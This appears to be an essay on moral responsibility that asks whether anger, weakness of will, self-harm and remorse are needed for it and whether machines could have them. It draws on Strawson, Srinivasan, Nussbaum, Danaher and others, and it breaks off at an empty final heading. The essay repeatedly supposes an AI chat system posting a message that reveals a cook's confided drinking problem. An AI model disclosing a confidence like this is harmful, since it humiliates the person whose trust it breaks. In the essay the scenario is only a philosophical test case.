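# Anger, Weakness of Will, Self-Harm and Remorse in Moral Responsibility, and Whether Machines Can Have Them

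## What moral responsibility asks of an agent

An agent is morally responsible for what it does if others can properly praise or blame it for doing it. This differs from obligation, the sense in which a rich country "has a moral responsibility" to help a poor one. It also differs from causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that a young child can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. Ordinary adults generally count as responsible, while small children and other animals generally do not. Philosophers long approached the subject through free will, but more recent work also asks what psychological features a responsible agent needs. Four candidates are anger at wrongs, weakness of will, self-harm and remorse. Weakness of will is intentionally and freely doing one thing while judging that another would be better. Self-harm is knowingly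 damaging one's own body or interests. Remorse is the pained recognition that one has wronged someone, with the wish to undo or repair the wrong. Whether a machine could ever be responsible depends in part on which of these, if any, responsibility requires.

A person can show anger, weakness of will, self-harm and remorse within a day. Dan runs a restaurant kitchen. A new cook, Ines, has served walnuts to a customer who asked for none, and Dan, who had warned her twice, is furious. He types a message in the staff group chat that calls her useless and mentions a drinking problem she had told him about in confidence. He thinks he ought to put the phone away and speak to her tomorrow, but he sends the message anyway. Later that night he is disgusted with himself. He cancels an interview the next morning for a job he badly wants, because he thinks he deserves nothing better than what he has.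 The next day he finds Ines, tells her that he wronged her, says so again in front of the others, and asks what he can do to put it right.

Suppose the restaurant had put an AI system in charge of the group chat, and the system had posted the same message. Ines might be just as humiliated, yet many people would hold whoever built or installed the system responsible instead. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) say that the intuition that robots are not moral agents is common and firm, but that intuitions carry little evidential weight. If the machine is not responsible, that might be because it lacks something Dan had before the act, the temper and the better judgment he overrode, or something that came after it, the self-disgust and the apology. Or it might not know what such a message does to a person.

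### Control and knowledge

Most theorists accept at least two conditions on responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. The agent must have the right sort of control over its actions, and must know certain things, such as what it is doing and the moral reasons that bear on it. Dan meets both conditions, because nobody forced him to send the message and he knew it was cruel.

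Philosophers disagree about what control consists in. One traditional answer is the ability to have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this answer in 1969 with a thought experiment. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and will tamper with Jones's deliberations if Jones shows signs of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics ask how Black can tell what Jones will do. If earlier causes settle it, anyone who thinks such causes rule out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If they don't, Jones may have been able to do otherwise after all.

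John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza drew a positive theory from Frankfurt's story, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats their theory as the most influential of its type. They ask whether the process that actually produced the act responds to reasons. A hypnotised man would do the same thing whatever reasons he had against it. Dan, though, would presumably have put the phone down if Ines had walked in or the owner had been reading over his shoulder. Fischer and Ravizza require the process to respond to reasons in an intelligible pattern, though not perfectly, and those reasons must include some moral ones.

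The knowledge condition is also complicated, because people can be to blame for their own ignorance. A doctor might give a patient the wrong type of blood without knowing it. Her ignorance is a good excuse if she checked the chart and the laboratory had made a rare error, but not if she skipped the chart to get to a golf game.

Both conditions fit deliberate wrongdoing best, and losing one's temper is seldom deliberate. Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas discuss a man who promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, gets absorbed in thinking about a paper, and drives past the shop. He didn't decide to break his promise, but he still seems to owe an apology. Murray and Vargas argue that the mechanisms steering his attention respond to reasons, so he had the relevant kind of control without deliberating. The same could be true of much of what people do in anger.

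A simple machine can look as if it meets both conditions. Computer scientists often describe an agent as a loop: it observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an available action, reaches a new state, and learns over time which choices produce the most of what its designers set as valuable. A program that plays the video game *Space Invaders* fits this description. It adjusts flexibly to circumstances and, in a thin sense, knows what its actions will do, but nobody thinks it deserves praise for saving the cities in the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empirical approaches lists what it may lack: long-term projects, a sense of right and wrong, consciousness, and some say over its own aims. A sense of right and wrong has become a less secure way to separate people from machines, since current AI systems can explain at length why it is wrong to expose a colleague's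 secret, though it is harder to say whether such an explanation amounts to a moral sense.

### Expressing one's values and being a fit target of blame

Ines might wonder whether the message shows what Dan really thinks of people who work for him. She might also demand an apology, and the owner might dock his pay. Gary Watson separated these two concerns in a 1996 paper. In his sense, an act is attributable to an agent when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, as Levy puts it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005). An agent is accountable for an act when others can fairly sanction her for it. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes the distinction as the difference between being responsible and holding someone responsible.

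An action can be attributable to someone even if it is unfair to hold them accountable for it. Susan Wolf, with whom Watson was arguing, imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to imprison and torture people as his father did. JoJo acts on his desires contentedly and without inner conflict, so his cruelty fully expresses his values. But his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong, and Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible. He lacks moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations. Watson agreed that accountability raises questions of fairness, because it brings demands and the prospect of harsh treatment. But he denied that attributability is shallow by comparison, because when we learn where someone stands on questions of value, we learn something morally serious about them.

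T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and other attributionists deny that accountability needs anything extra. They hold that if an act reflects an agent's own evaluative judgments, others may blame the agent for it, even if the agent could not have been expected to see that the act was wrong. On this view, the main question about the chat system would be whether its message reflected its own evaluative judgments. Watson's view requires more, because he argued that a moral demand makes sense only if its target can understand it.

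Dan is a slightly awkward case for attributability because he judged that sending the message was wrong even as he sent it, so the message may not have expressed his values. But attributability theories usually require only that the agent could govern his conduct by his values, and Dan could.

### Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"

Much of the current discussion stems from P. F. Strawson's British Academy lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which took up a dispute about determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The "optimists" defended blame and punishment as useful ways of regulating behaviour, whether or not determinism is true. The "pessimists" objected that usefulness is the wrong sort of justification, and that people deserve blame only if they have a freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson agreed that the optimists had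 left something out, but he thought it was a set of ordinary human attitudes rather than a special kind of freedom.

Strawson begins with how much people mind what others intend towards them. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt will make me resent him much. Strawson calls resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes, meaning that they respond to the good will, ill will or indifference people show in what they do. These attitudes reflect a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill. The person on the receiving end feels resentment or gratitude, while a bystander feels indignation on someone else's behalf. The person on whom the demand falls feels guilt, remorse or a sense of obligation. Strawson ties the demand closely to these feelings, writing that "the making of the demand is the proneness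 to such attitudes."

People can also step back and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing another person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. They can still feel pity, fear and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. They can fight or negotiate with that person, but only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. Someone with the participant attitude is involved in a relationship and open to the whole range of reactive feeling. The two attitudes are not strictly exclusive. A tired friend or a curious psychologist can look at a normal adult objectively for a while, though Strawson doubts that human beings could do so for long.

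This contrast explains a difference between two sorts of plea. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" remove or soften resentment over one act without changing the agent's standing. "He's only a child" means that the demand does not yet apply to the agent himself. Watson later called the first sort excuses and the second exemptions. If Dan's phone had sent a draft by itself, he would have an excuse; if he had been suffering from a psychotic delusion, others would exempt him. The chat system could in principle have an excuse, for instance if someone had fed it a forged note in which Ines agreed to the disclosure. But people commonly have the intuition that machines need no excuse, because the demand never applied to them. Strawson includes among those whom people exempt anyone "wholly impervious to the self-reactive attitudes", such as guilt and remorse.

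Strawson answers that determinism could not show everyone to be ignorant, coerced or deranged, and that no theoretical conviction could make human beings give up participant attitudes altogether. Some critics doubt that people are so deeply committed to these attitudes. Others worry about the order of explanation. On one reading, which Watson set out, being responsible is to be understood through the practice of holding people responsible, rather than the other way around. The practice then looks immune to criticism, however bad it is. Oddly, chat systems might also become responsible just because enough people came to resent them. Strawson can partly answer this worry, since he allows plenty of room for criticism within the practice. A person who resents a toddler is making a mistake by the practice's own standards, and a person who resents a machine may be making a similar one. R. Jay Wallace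 goes further and bases the standards on fairness, asking when it is fair to hold someone to a moral demand.

### Four ways a trait can be tied to responsibility

Hakli and Mäkelä list capacities that people have proposed as necessary for moral agency, including emotions, weakness of will, consciousness, empathy and moral reasoning. They also describe the usual argument against responsible robots, in which a critic picks a capacity, declares it necessary, and points out that robots lack it. Engineers then promise it for the next generation of robots. This exchange seldom settles the dispute, partly because "necessary for responsibility" can mean several things.

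The strongest claim is that the trait is part of what responsibility is. Strawson's remark about people impervious to guilt and remorse suggests a claim of this kind, but his text supports it less directly than it may seem to. Proneness to resentment is part of holding someone responsible, but it does not follow that one must be able to feel resentment in order to be responsible. Strawson closes this gap by arguing that the personal, vicarious and self-directed attitudes come together, and that anyone with one type and no trace of the others would be "a moral idiot or a saint". But he says that they are connected "humanly", through common roots in human nature and human communities, which leaves open whether these attitudes would have to come together in something that is not human.

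A trait may instead be needed to acquire moral competence. Strawson observes that parents treat young children partly as things to train and partly as people to be cross with or grateful to, and that these rehearsals of adult attitudes gradually become the real attitudes. Perhaps no child learns what a wrong is without having been angry, been sorry and been the object of someone's anger. If so, the trait matters because it leads to competence, and a machine that acquired the same competence another way would be no worse off without it. Hakli and Mäkelä would dispute that conclusion. They use Alfred Mele's example of psychological twins with identical capacities, one of whom developed them authentically while the other got them through outside manipulation, and argue that only the first is autonomous. On their view, a robot with every capacity on the list might still not be responsible, because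 engineers put the capacities there.

Or the trait may be evidence of competence. Dan's apology gives Ines reason to think he understands what he did to her. If someone never showed remorse, others would wonder whether he understood moral reasons, but he might understand them, and others might find that out in another way. An apology is also good evidence of understanding only if the speaker would not have apologized without understanding.

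Finally, a trait may accompany responsibility in human beings without being required for it. Responsible adults get hungry, for example, but nobody thinks a creature without hunger would be exempt from blame. Weakness of will may be such a trait, since it looks more like a defect than a qualification for responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä remark that it may be in nobody's interest to build weak-willed robots. If a trait only accompanies responsibility, whether a machine has it does not settle whether the machine can be responsible.

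### Feeling, function and language models

Each of the four traits has a felt side and a side that affects thought and action. Dan's anger was unpleasant, and it also fixed his attention on Ines's mistake and made a cruel message attractive. Philosophers call the felt side "phenomenal consciousness". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like, from the inside, to be in it. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) contrasts this with access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available to memory, reasoning and other mental systems. The standard example used to distinguish the two is the philosophical zombie, an imagined duplicate of a human being that works in exactly the same way but feels nothing. It snatches its hand from a hot stove and screams, but is not in pain. A moral zombie would do the same in moral matters, shouting at Ines and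 apologising without feeling anger or remorse. A functional emotion is an internal state that performs some of the functions of an emotion, whether or not anyone feels it.

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility requires felt experience. Some arguments that seem to show that it does are really about function. Several philosophers hold that a sleepwalker is not responsible because information is not widely shared across his mind, so his conduct responds to few reasons and does not reflect his values as a whole. This is a reason to require such access to information, but it would count against a zombie's being responsible only if that access were impossible without felt experience.

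The system in Dan's restaurant would today most likely be a language model, a neural network that engineers train to continue text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. A training program compares the network's prediction of the next word, or piece of a word, with the one that actually follows, adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction, and repeats this across a vast body of mostly human writing. Further training on example conversations and on scores for better and worse answers turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions. To make it an agent, a developer places the model inside an ordinary program that supplies a goal and tools, such as a search engine or a way to post in a group chat. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the text, and runs the model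 again, until the task is done or someone stops it. This is the same loop as the *Space Invaders* player's, with text in place of the screen and joystick. Because human writing is full of people losing their tempers and saying sorry, a language model can produce the words for either, whether or not it has any state that functions as anger or remorse.

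## Anger and how it holds people to account

In the restaurant kitchen, Dan is furious with Ines over the walnuts, and Ines is furious with Dan once she reads the group chat. Through her anger, she identifies a wrong, blames Dan for it and expects him to answer for it. Philosophers disagree about whether people need anger to do this and whether anger is a good way to do it.

### From a wrong to an apology

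Anger is a response to an apparent wrong, and *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) uses this to distinguish it from disappointment. Someone disappointed by a friend's betrayal wishes the friend hadn't done it, while someone angry about it sees it as something the friend shouldn't have done. On Srinivasan's view, a person can be angry in this way without believing that the act was wrong. Ines could be briefly angry with the customer for complaining while knowing that the customer did nothing wrong.

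The angry person also forms a view of the wrongdoer's will, which is why the excuses Strawson describes can dispel anger. If Ines learned that Dan's phone had sent the message by itself, she would be just as humiliated but would have no reason to resent him.

The angry person then feels an urge to act, usually by confronting whoever wronged them. The aim of this urge is the most disputed part of anger. Aristotle defined anger as a pained desire for revenge after a perceived slight, and thought that revenge ends it. Srinivasan thinks that many angry people want recognition instead. A woman betrayed by a friend may want him to see the pain he caused. Seeing it will probably hurt him, so in a sense she wants him to suffer. But it would do nothing for her if he broke a leg or fell ill, because she wants him to suffer by sharing her pain.

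Ines also makes a demand, partly on Dan and partly on everyone else. Srinivasan describes anger as a way of communicating publicly that something was wrong and calling on others to see it the same way. Even if Ines said nothing for a week, she would probably still want the other cooks to see that Dan had treated her badly.

Anger can subside in several ways. An excuse removes the reason for it. An apology can satisfy someone who wants recognition, but someone who wants revenge might be happier to see Dan lose his job. Dan tells Ines that he wronged her and then repeats it in front of the others, so he answers her demands on both him and them. Sometimes anger fades even though nobody has answered it.

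Srinivasan calls anger apt when it fits what happened, whatever its effects. She gives several conditions for this, though not a complete analysis. There must have been a genuine moral violation, and the angry person must know about it, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. A man who stays furious for life because a guest lied about liking his cooking is angry out of proportion. A man who gets angry at everything his wife does is not aptly angry when she happens to lie to him, because the lie isn't why he is angry. Dan has a real reason to be angry at Ines, since she ignored two warnings, but his anger is out of proportion, and the walnuts gave him no reason to mention her drinking.

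### The dispute over anger's value

The Stoics wanted to get rid of anger altogether. Seneca described it as a frenzy for weapons, blood and punishment, in which the avenger is ready to be ruined along with his victim. Aristotle and his followers thought moderate anger was a mark of virtue. Strawson's view is even further from the Stoics', since he doubted that human beings could give up resentment and still have ordinary relationships.

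Martha Nussbaum defends a position close to the Stoic one. In *Transitional Anger* (2015) she argues that anger is irrational because it rests either on magical thinking or on defective values. Her book *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), as Thomason's review describes it, presents these as a choice between two roads. On the road of payback, the angry person supposes that hurting the offender will somehow undo the harm, but if Dan lost his job, Ines's secret would still be out. On the road of status, the angry person wants to bring the offender down in order to stand higher by comparison. This might work, but Nussbaum thinks it is narcissistic because it treats an injury as a matter of rank. She makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger, which consists only of the thought that something outrageous has happened and that someone must do something about it.

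Srinivasan rejects the assumption that anger always includes a wish for revenge. She cites Myles Burnyeat, who argues that Christianity wore away the old code of honour and so made common a kind of anger without any desire for revenge, which ancient philosophers could not have imagined. If angry people can want recognition instead, they need not take either of Nussbaum's roads. This anger seems different from Transition-Anger, although Nussbaum might reply that they are the same. Transition-Anger is about what should happen next, whereas Ines wants Dan in particular to understand what he did to her, and she may want this even if it improves nothing.

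What angry people want is partly an empirical question, and some of the evidence favours Nussbaum's description. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) reviews experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even at a loss to themselves, and brain studies suggesting that they may enjoy doing so. Work by Carlsmith and Darley suggests that people match punishment to how blameworthy the offender is, and are unlikely to support restorative justice unless it includes some deserved punishment. But this research concerns punishment, and people can want a wrongdoer punished without being angry, or be angry and want only an apology. It therefore shows that the wish for payback is common, but not that it is part of anger.

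Another objection to anger is that it makes things worse. In 1965 the writer James Baldwin debated William F. Buckley, a conservative magazine editor, at the Cambridge Union, on whether the American dream had come at the expense of black Americans. Buckley did not deny that discrimination was dreadful, but he asked what good it did to dwell on it and warned that white people would meet a radical confrontation with force. Srinivasan finds the same kind of argument in advice to women to be less shrill and to gay activists to be less strident.

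Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally backfires, but she denies that this settles whether anyone should be angry. Suppose an unfaithful lover says, "Don't get angry, it'll only make me cheat more." He may be right about the effects, but he has given his partner another reason to be angry, because he has treated her complaint as a problem to manage. Strawson would say he has taken up the objective attitude towards her. Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Appreciating a painting has a value beyond knowing it is beautiful, and being angry at an injustice may have a value beyond knowing it is unjust. The comparison will not persuade a sceptic who thinks only right action matters, and Srinivasan mostly replies that the same scepticism would threaten the value of truth and knowledge too.

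If Srinivasan is right, people whose anger is both apt and harmful to them must choose between registering the wrong for what it is and trying to improve their position. She calls having to make this choice "affective injustice", a second injustice on top of the one that made them angry. She does not conclude that they should always choose anger, and she finds something callous in telling a victim to stay angry, since this can turn the victim into an instrument of someone else's cause. She argues that Buckley and those who argue as he did need to explain why anger's bad effects should always take priority over its aptness.

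Others deny that anger generally backfires. The poet and essayist Audre Lorde held that women's anger at racism can give them energy and help them see their own oppression clearly. Myisha Cherry builds on this in *The Case for Rage* (2021), which defends a kind of anger at racism she calls Lordean rage. Srinivasan doubts that white America would have been willing to embrace Martin Luther King's vision without the threat of Malcolm X's defiance.

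But neither side in this dispute gives much support to the idea that a responsible agent must be able to feel anger. If Nussbaum is right, a fully rational person would never feel ordinary anger, and it would be odd to exempt someone from blame because she was fully rational. Srinivasan thinks that a person who is unmoved by injustice is missing something. But she imagines this person forming all the correct moral beliefs and doing all her duties, and says she has done nothing wrong. This description suggests that the person is responsible for her conduct.

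### Holding someone responsible without anger

Suppose the owner of the restaurant has never been angry. She reads Dan's message, judges that he has wronged Ines, tells him to apologise and docks his pay. On some readings of Strawson, she has not held Dan responsible, though she seems to have, because Strawson ties making a moral demand to being prone to feelings like resentment.

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), Wallace links holding someone responsible to resentment, indignation and guilt, but he does not require a person to feel any of these emotions on each occasion. It can be enough to believe that one of them would be appropriate. This seems right about ordinary cases, since someone too tired to be angry with a colleague can still hold him to his promise.

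The owner is a more extreme case, since she has never felt the emotion that she judges appropriate. She could still learn which acts warrant resentment, much as a colour-blind driver can know that the top light is red and that red means stop. Like the driver, though, she would depend on other people. In a community where nobody had ever been angry, it is less clear what it would mean to believe that anger was appropriate. Perhaps its members would say instead that someone had failed to meet a fair demand and owed an answer for it, and this may be all that is needed to hold people to account.

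Macnamara's *Holding others responsible* distinguishes holding responsible as deep moral appraisal from holding responsible as accountability, and argues that the distinction exposes an awkwardness in Wallace's account. The owner can make the appraisal, since she can judge what Dan's message reveals about him. She can also hold him to account by insisting that he answer to Ines. But she can't resent him, and whether this matters depends on whether resentment is part of holding someone to account or only usually accompanies it.

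Some real people may come close to the owner. Watson considered Gandhi and King in a 1987 paper, and according to Menges's *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, they confronted their oppressors without blaming them in an objectionable way. They certainly made moral demands. But a person can avoid objectionable blame and still be angry. Nussbaum also appeals to King. According to *Anger and Forgiveness*, a review of her book in Prospect magazine, she accepts that his speeches may have been impassioned but finds in them no wish for wrongdoers to suffer. So King was not angry by Aristotle's definition, though he may well have been by Srinivasan's. His example shows that people can hold others to account without wanting payback, but it doesn't settle whether they could do so without any anger.

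Some philosophers would still argue that a responsible agent must be able to hold herself and others to account, because otherwise her self-control will be limited, and that holding anyone to account takes moral feeling. The first claim is plausible, since someone who could never see herself as answerable to others would lack an important check on what she does. But the owner's case casts doubt on the second.

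A better argument for anger might be that people without it would miss some wrongs. Lorde's remark about clarity suggests this, and several feminist philosophers have followed her. A woman may realise that a joke was an insult only because it made her angry. If so, the owner might miss things that Ines would spot at once. But anger is an unreliable guide. Glen Pettigrove argues that it damages people's ability to weigh evidence. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi 2025) reports Kate Manne's point that reactive attitudes often track power instead of wrongs, so that people get angry at members of vulnerable groups for stepping out of line. The owner's calm would protect her from some of these mistakes. At most, anger is one way to become and stay good at recognising wrongs, and careful listening may be another.

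An accountable agent is by definition a fit target of anger. According to Wallace, what makes someone a fit target is the power to grasp moral reasons and control their behaviour by them. Dan has this power, and so would the owner. Someone who never gets angry can therefore still deserve other people's anger.

Srinivasan's account of recognition raises a difficulty for this answer. If Ines wants Dan to share her pain, only someone who can feel that kind of pain could give her what she wants. But people are also aptly angry with those who will never share their pain, such as the unrepentant and the dead. So it seems someone can deserve anger without being able to satisfy it.

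### Anger at machines

People often get angry at machines. In *Rage Against the Machine*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes fuming at a supermarket checkout that locks its user out as a suspected thief, and resenting an app for sending so many notifications. Such anger might be aimed at the machine, its designers, or both. The checkout largely reflects a company's interest in preventing theft, so anger at it may really be anger at the company. Cargile Williams thinks this explanation works less well for ChatGPT, because its designers do not directly determine what it produces.

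Cargile Williams proposes that these responses belong to a third stance, between Strawson's participant and objective attitudes, in which people appraise a machine and feel personally involved with it but do not treat it as responsible. On this account, the participant attitude makes sense only between parties who can reason with each other and contest the norms that bind them. ChatGPT can only play-act at this, though Cargile Williams allows that later machines might do better. Because the condition concerns reasoning, a machine could in principle meet it without having felt anything.

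Psychologists have tried to measure how much people blame machines. In one experiment by Furlough and colleagues, which Stedtler and Leventi describe, participants divided blame for a failure among a robot, a human and the surrounding conditions. The experimenters portrayed the robot as autonomous to some participants and as non-autonomous to others. Participants blamed the non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and the autonomous one almost as much as the human. People don't resent their surroundings, so "blame" for the surroundings or the non-autonomous robot probably means no more than "cause". It is hard to be sure that it means more than that for the autonomous robot.

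Other findings suggest that people do sometimes mean more. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) brings together research on blaming and punishing AI. In several studies, participants blamed people more than AI systems for the same act, but still gave the AI some of the blame. When Stuart and Kneer asked participants whether a robot knew that harm would occur or only "knew" it, in quotation marks, participants chose the literal sense.

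Punishment is a stricter test, especially when the punisher has to give something up. Ferdig and Mishra had participants share money with a computer program, which gave them an unfair split. Participants were willing to give up some of their own money if the computer also got less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. This looks more like spite than a judgment about causes. Lima and colleagues asked people about harms that AI systems had caused in settings such as war and medicine. Participants rated the AI as moderately responsible and said they wanted to punish it. But they thought punishment could at best reform the AI, and did not expect it to work as retribution or to deter the AI from repeating its mistakes. Most were also unwilling to give AI systems the assets or independence that the researchers took punishment to require.

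One reason to treat the impulse to blame robots as a mistake, and the considered judgment as people's real view, is that some of what shapes the impulse looks irrelevant. Danaher describes a study by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomous it was, which makes some sense, but less responsible if it explained what it was doing. In another study, people held robots less responsible when they looked less human. Neither explaining itself nor looking human affects whether a robot has the capacities that blame requires.

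### The retribution gap

Danaher argues that this readiness to blame will cause trouble as robots take on more work. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, and many legal philosophers think they are right to. Robots that act without human control will cause more harm, if only because they will do more things. People will want to blame the robots or their makers, but in many cases neither will deserve it. Danaher calls this the retribution gap.

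He distinguishes it from a gap in compensation, which he thinks the law can fill fairly easily. Strict liability can make a manufacturer pay whether or not it was at fault, and an insurance fund can pay if nobody else does, but an insurer can't deserve punishment on someone else's behalf. Courts have awarded large sums for harms caused by machines for decades. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, cites a 1983 case in which a jury awarded $10 million over a killing by a robot.

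The claim that neither robots nor their makers deserve blame needs the most defence. Danaher doubts that robots have the mental states that blame requires, such as intentions and knowledge of the harm. One reason is that the best systems of the time, such as chess programs and face recognition, did not work the way human minds do and did not need anything like beliefs. Language models have weakened that reason, though his doubts about whether any program has real intentions still stand. A system that learns may also do things its makers neither intended nor foresaw. Such systems are built by large teams, so each person bears little of whatever blame remains. Danaher considers whether it is reckless to build any autonomous machine that could do harm, but he objects that we do not judge the makers of other useful devices this way.

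A strict believer in deserved punishment could reply that there is no gap, because if nobody deserves to be punished, nobody is escaping a punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts this, and says that his gap lies between what people want and what would be right. He thinks it matters because people may find scapegoats, or lose faith in a legal system that offers them no culprit. Something like this may have happened after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, when people near Phoenix reportedly threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

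Perhaps people could take their anger out on the machine, as Danaher recalls Basil Fawlty doing in the television comedy *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. This might relieve the feeling, but only by a kind of self-deception, and it would give companies a reason to make their robots look more human so that customers would blame the robots instead. Another proposal is to make senior managers answerable for their robots as commanders are for their troops. Danaher thinks this could work but notes that it can go badly wrong. After the Second World War, an American tribunal sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his soldiers' crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly had not known about the crimes.

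People might also learn to distrust their desire for retribution. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) tries to undermine the intuitions behind the retribution gap by explaining how people came to have them. Danaher leaves room for this kind of reply, since he suggests that the gap could be an opportunity for those who oppose retributive punishment.

Tigard instead starts with what people do when they hold others responsible, and asks which of these practices they could direct at machines. These might include sanctions. If a system learns from feedback, people can respond to what it does in ways that change what it does next, much as they fine corporations without expecting them to feel sorry. He admits that this falls short of the full responsibility of human beings, and that sanctions would be less likely to work on a system more intelligent than people. In a related paper, he denies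 that technology creates a responsibility gap at all, because responsibility has several forms and some of them remain available.

Tigard may be right about sanctions, but they don't fill the gap Danaher describes. If the restaurant's chat system posted the message about Ines, its developers could correct the system by retraining it, but this would not give it what it deserved or give Ines the recognition she wants. The participants in Lima's research seem to have felt this difference, since they thought punishment could reform an AI but not serve as retribution.

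Ungless and colleagues call the resulting problem a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to a harm leaves the victims and the public unsatisfied. They think researchers should find out what would satisfy people, even if an AI cannot really be culpable. Trystan Goetze had objected that blame without a responsible subject "is merely shouting into the void". They reply that such shouting can help victims, and that publicly condemning an AI's behaviour shows developers what standards people expect. It is unclear which punishments would achieve even this, because people may not think that deleting a program harms it. Blaming the machine may also let someone else avoid responsibility. When a chatbot gave an Air Canada customer wrong information, the airline tried to distance itself from the chatbot's statements. The ruling held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's accuracy as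 for that of its own website.

Ines should therefore look first at the people around the system. If the owner gave it access to what Ines had said in confidence, and never asked what it might post, then the owner wronged her and is a fit target of her anger. But if everyone took reasonable care and the system cannot wrong anybody, then by Srinivasan's conditions there was no moral violation, and Ines's anger is inapt, even if it is natural. There is then nobody she could aptly hold to account, although the same act would have been a serious wrong if a person had done it.

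## Anger and other emotions in machines

Dan was furious when he sent his message about Ines. Whether the restaurant's chat system could also be furious if it posted the same words depends on what anger is. This would not settle whether the system was responsible, since it seems that someone who never gets angry can still be responsible. But anger was part of why Dan acted as he did, and something like it might lead a machine to do harm. If anger also helps people notice wrongs, a machine without it might miss some.

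### What an emotion is

When Dan gets angry, he feels a certain way, his body changes, and he judges what Ines has done. Theories of emotion differ on which of these is the anger and which only accompany it.

William James thought that anger is a feeling of changes in the body. In an 1884 passage that *Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya, 2024) quotes, he said that these changes come before the emotion, whereas most people suppose they come after it. On this view, seeing the returned plate directly makes Dan go red and clench his jaw, and his anger is his feeling of those changes. If James was right, a language model cannot be angry, because it has no body in which such changes could happen. A robot has something closer to a body, but it would also have to feel the changes there.

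Nussbaum thinks instead that emotions are judgments. For her, to be angry, Dan must believe that someone has willingly done significant damage to him or to something close to him, and that it would be right to punish whoever did it. If he learned that another cook had plated the dish, his anger would shift or fade. She does not think the body matters in the same way, since a slow pulse wouldn't lead anyone to conclude that a mourner wasn't grieving. This theory makes it much easier to attribute emotions to machines. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom Vaidya discusses, argue that nothing prevents ChatGPT from having the beliefs that make up an emotion. But Nussbaum's account of anger requires a belief about damage to oneself or to something close, and it isn't obvious what would count as close to ChatGPT.

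Many psychologists describe an emotion as an appraisal together with a readiness to act. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), a person appraises a situation by evaluating whether it is new, whether it bears on what she cares about, whether she can control it, and who caused it. The same event can therefore frighten one person and excite another. The emotion then changes how the person thinks and acts. Fear narrows attention to the threat and speeds up decisions about it, while anger inclines people to confront someone and makes them more sensitive to broken norms. A machine could do all of this without a biological body, but it would need concerns of its own, and its appraisals would have to change more than its choice of words.

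The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that people construct emotions by using learned concepts to make sense of their bodily sensations and surroundings. A pounding heart might become anger during an argument and excitement at a football match. A language model has learned something about the concept of anger from human writing, but it has no bodily sensations to which it could apply the concept.

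### Anger that someone has calmed

Vaidya attacks what he calls the naïve argument against emotions in machines. According to this argument, anything that has emotions must be able to feel, and machines cannot feel, so they cannot have emotions. He rejects the first premise because of what people can do to their own anger.

Suppose Dan had practised meditation and breathing exercises for years. Looking at the returned plate, he slows his breathing until his heart rate drops, his jaw loosens and the hot feeling goes away. He still judges that Ines did wrong by ignoring two warnings, and he may act on that judgment tomorrow. Vaidya would say that Dan is still angry. If so, anger can outlast both the feeling and the tension, so neither is essential to it. The judgment remains, and Vaidya thinks a machine could make it if it had general intelligence and could use the judgment in its reasoning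 and action. But he thinks rage is essentially a felt state, so a machine could be angry but not enraged.

One objection is that Dan had one kind of anger when his heart was racing and a slightly different kind when it slowed. Vaidya replies that this would create far too many kinds of anger, since even a drop in pulse too small to notice would produce a new one.

It is harder to answer someone who says that Dan has stopped being angry. Vaidya answers that Dan still has a reason to act, which he would have lost if the judgment had disappeared along with the feeling. But this shows only that the judgment survives, not that it is anger. The restaurant owner who has never been angry also judges that Dan wronged Ines, and she has a reason to dock his pay. If that judgment were enough for anger, she would have been angry. Vaidya has to make a similar choice about someone who is terrified on a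 bridge he knows is safe. He says that this person has feelings like those of fear but need not be afraid, which few people in that position would accept.

Even if calm Dan is still angry, he could start feeling angry again at any moment. The naïve argument requires only that an angry being have the capacity to feel, which Dan still has. His case suggests that people can have episodes of anger they don't feel, but it doesn't show whether a machine that could never feel anything could be angry. Vaidya says he wants to show that the naïve argument needs scrutiny, not to prove that machines can have emotions, and he succeeds.

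### Anger as arithmetic

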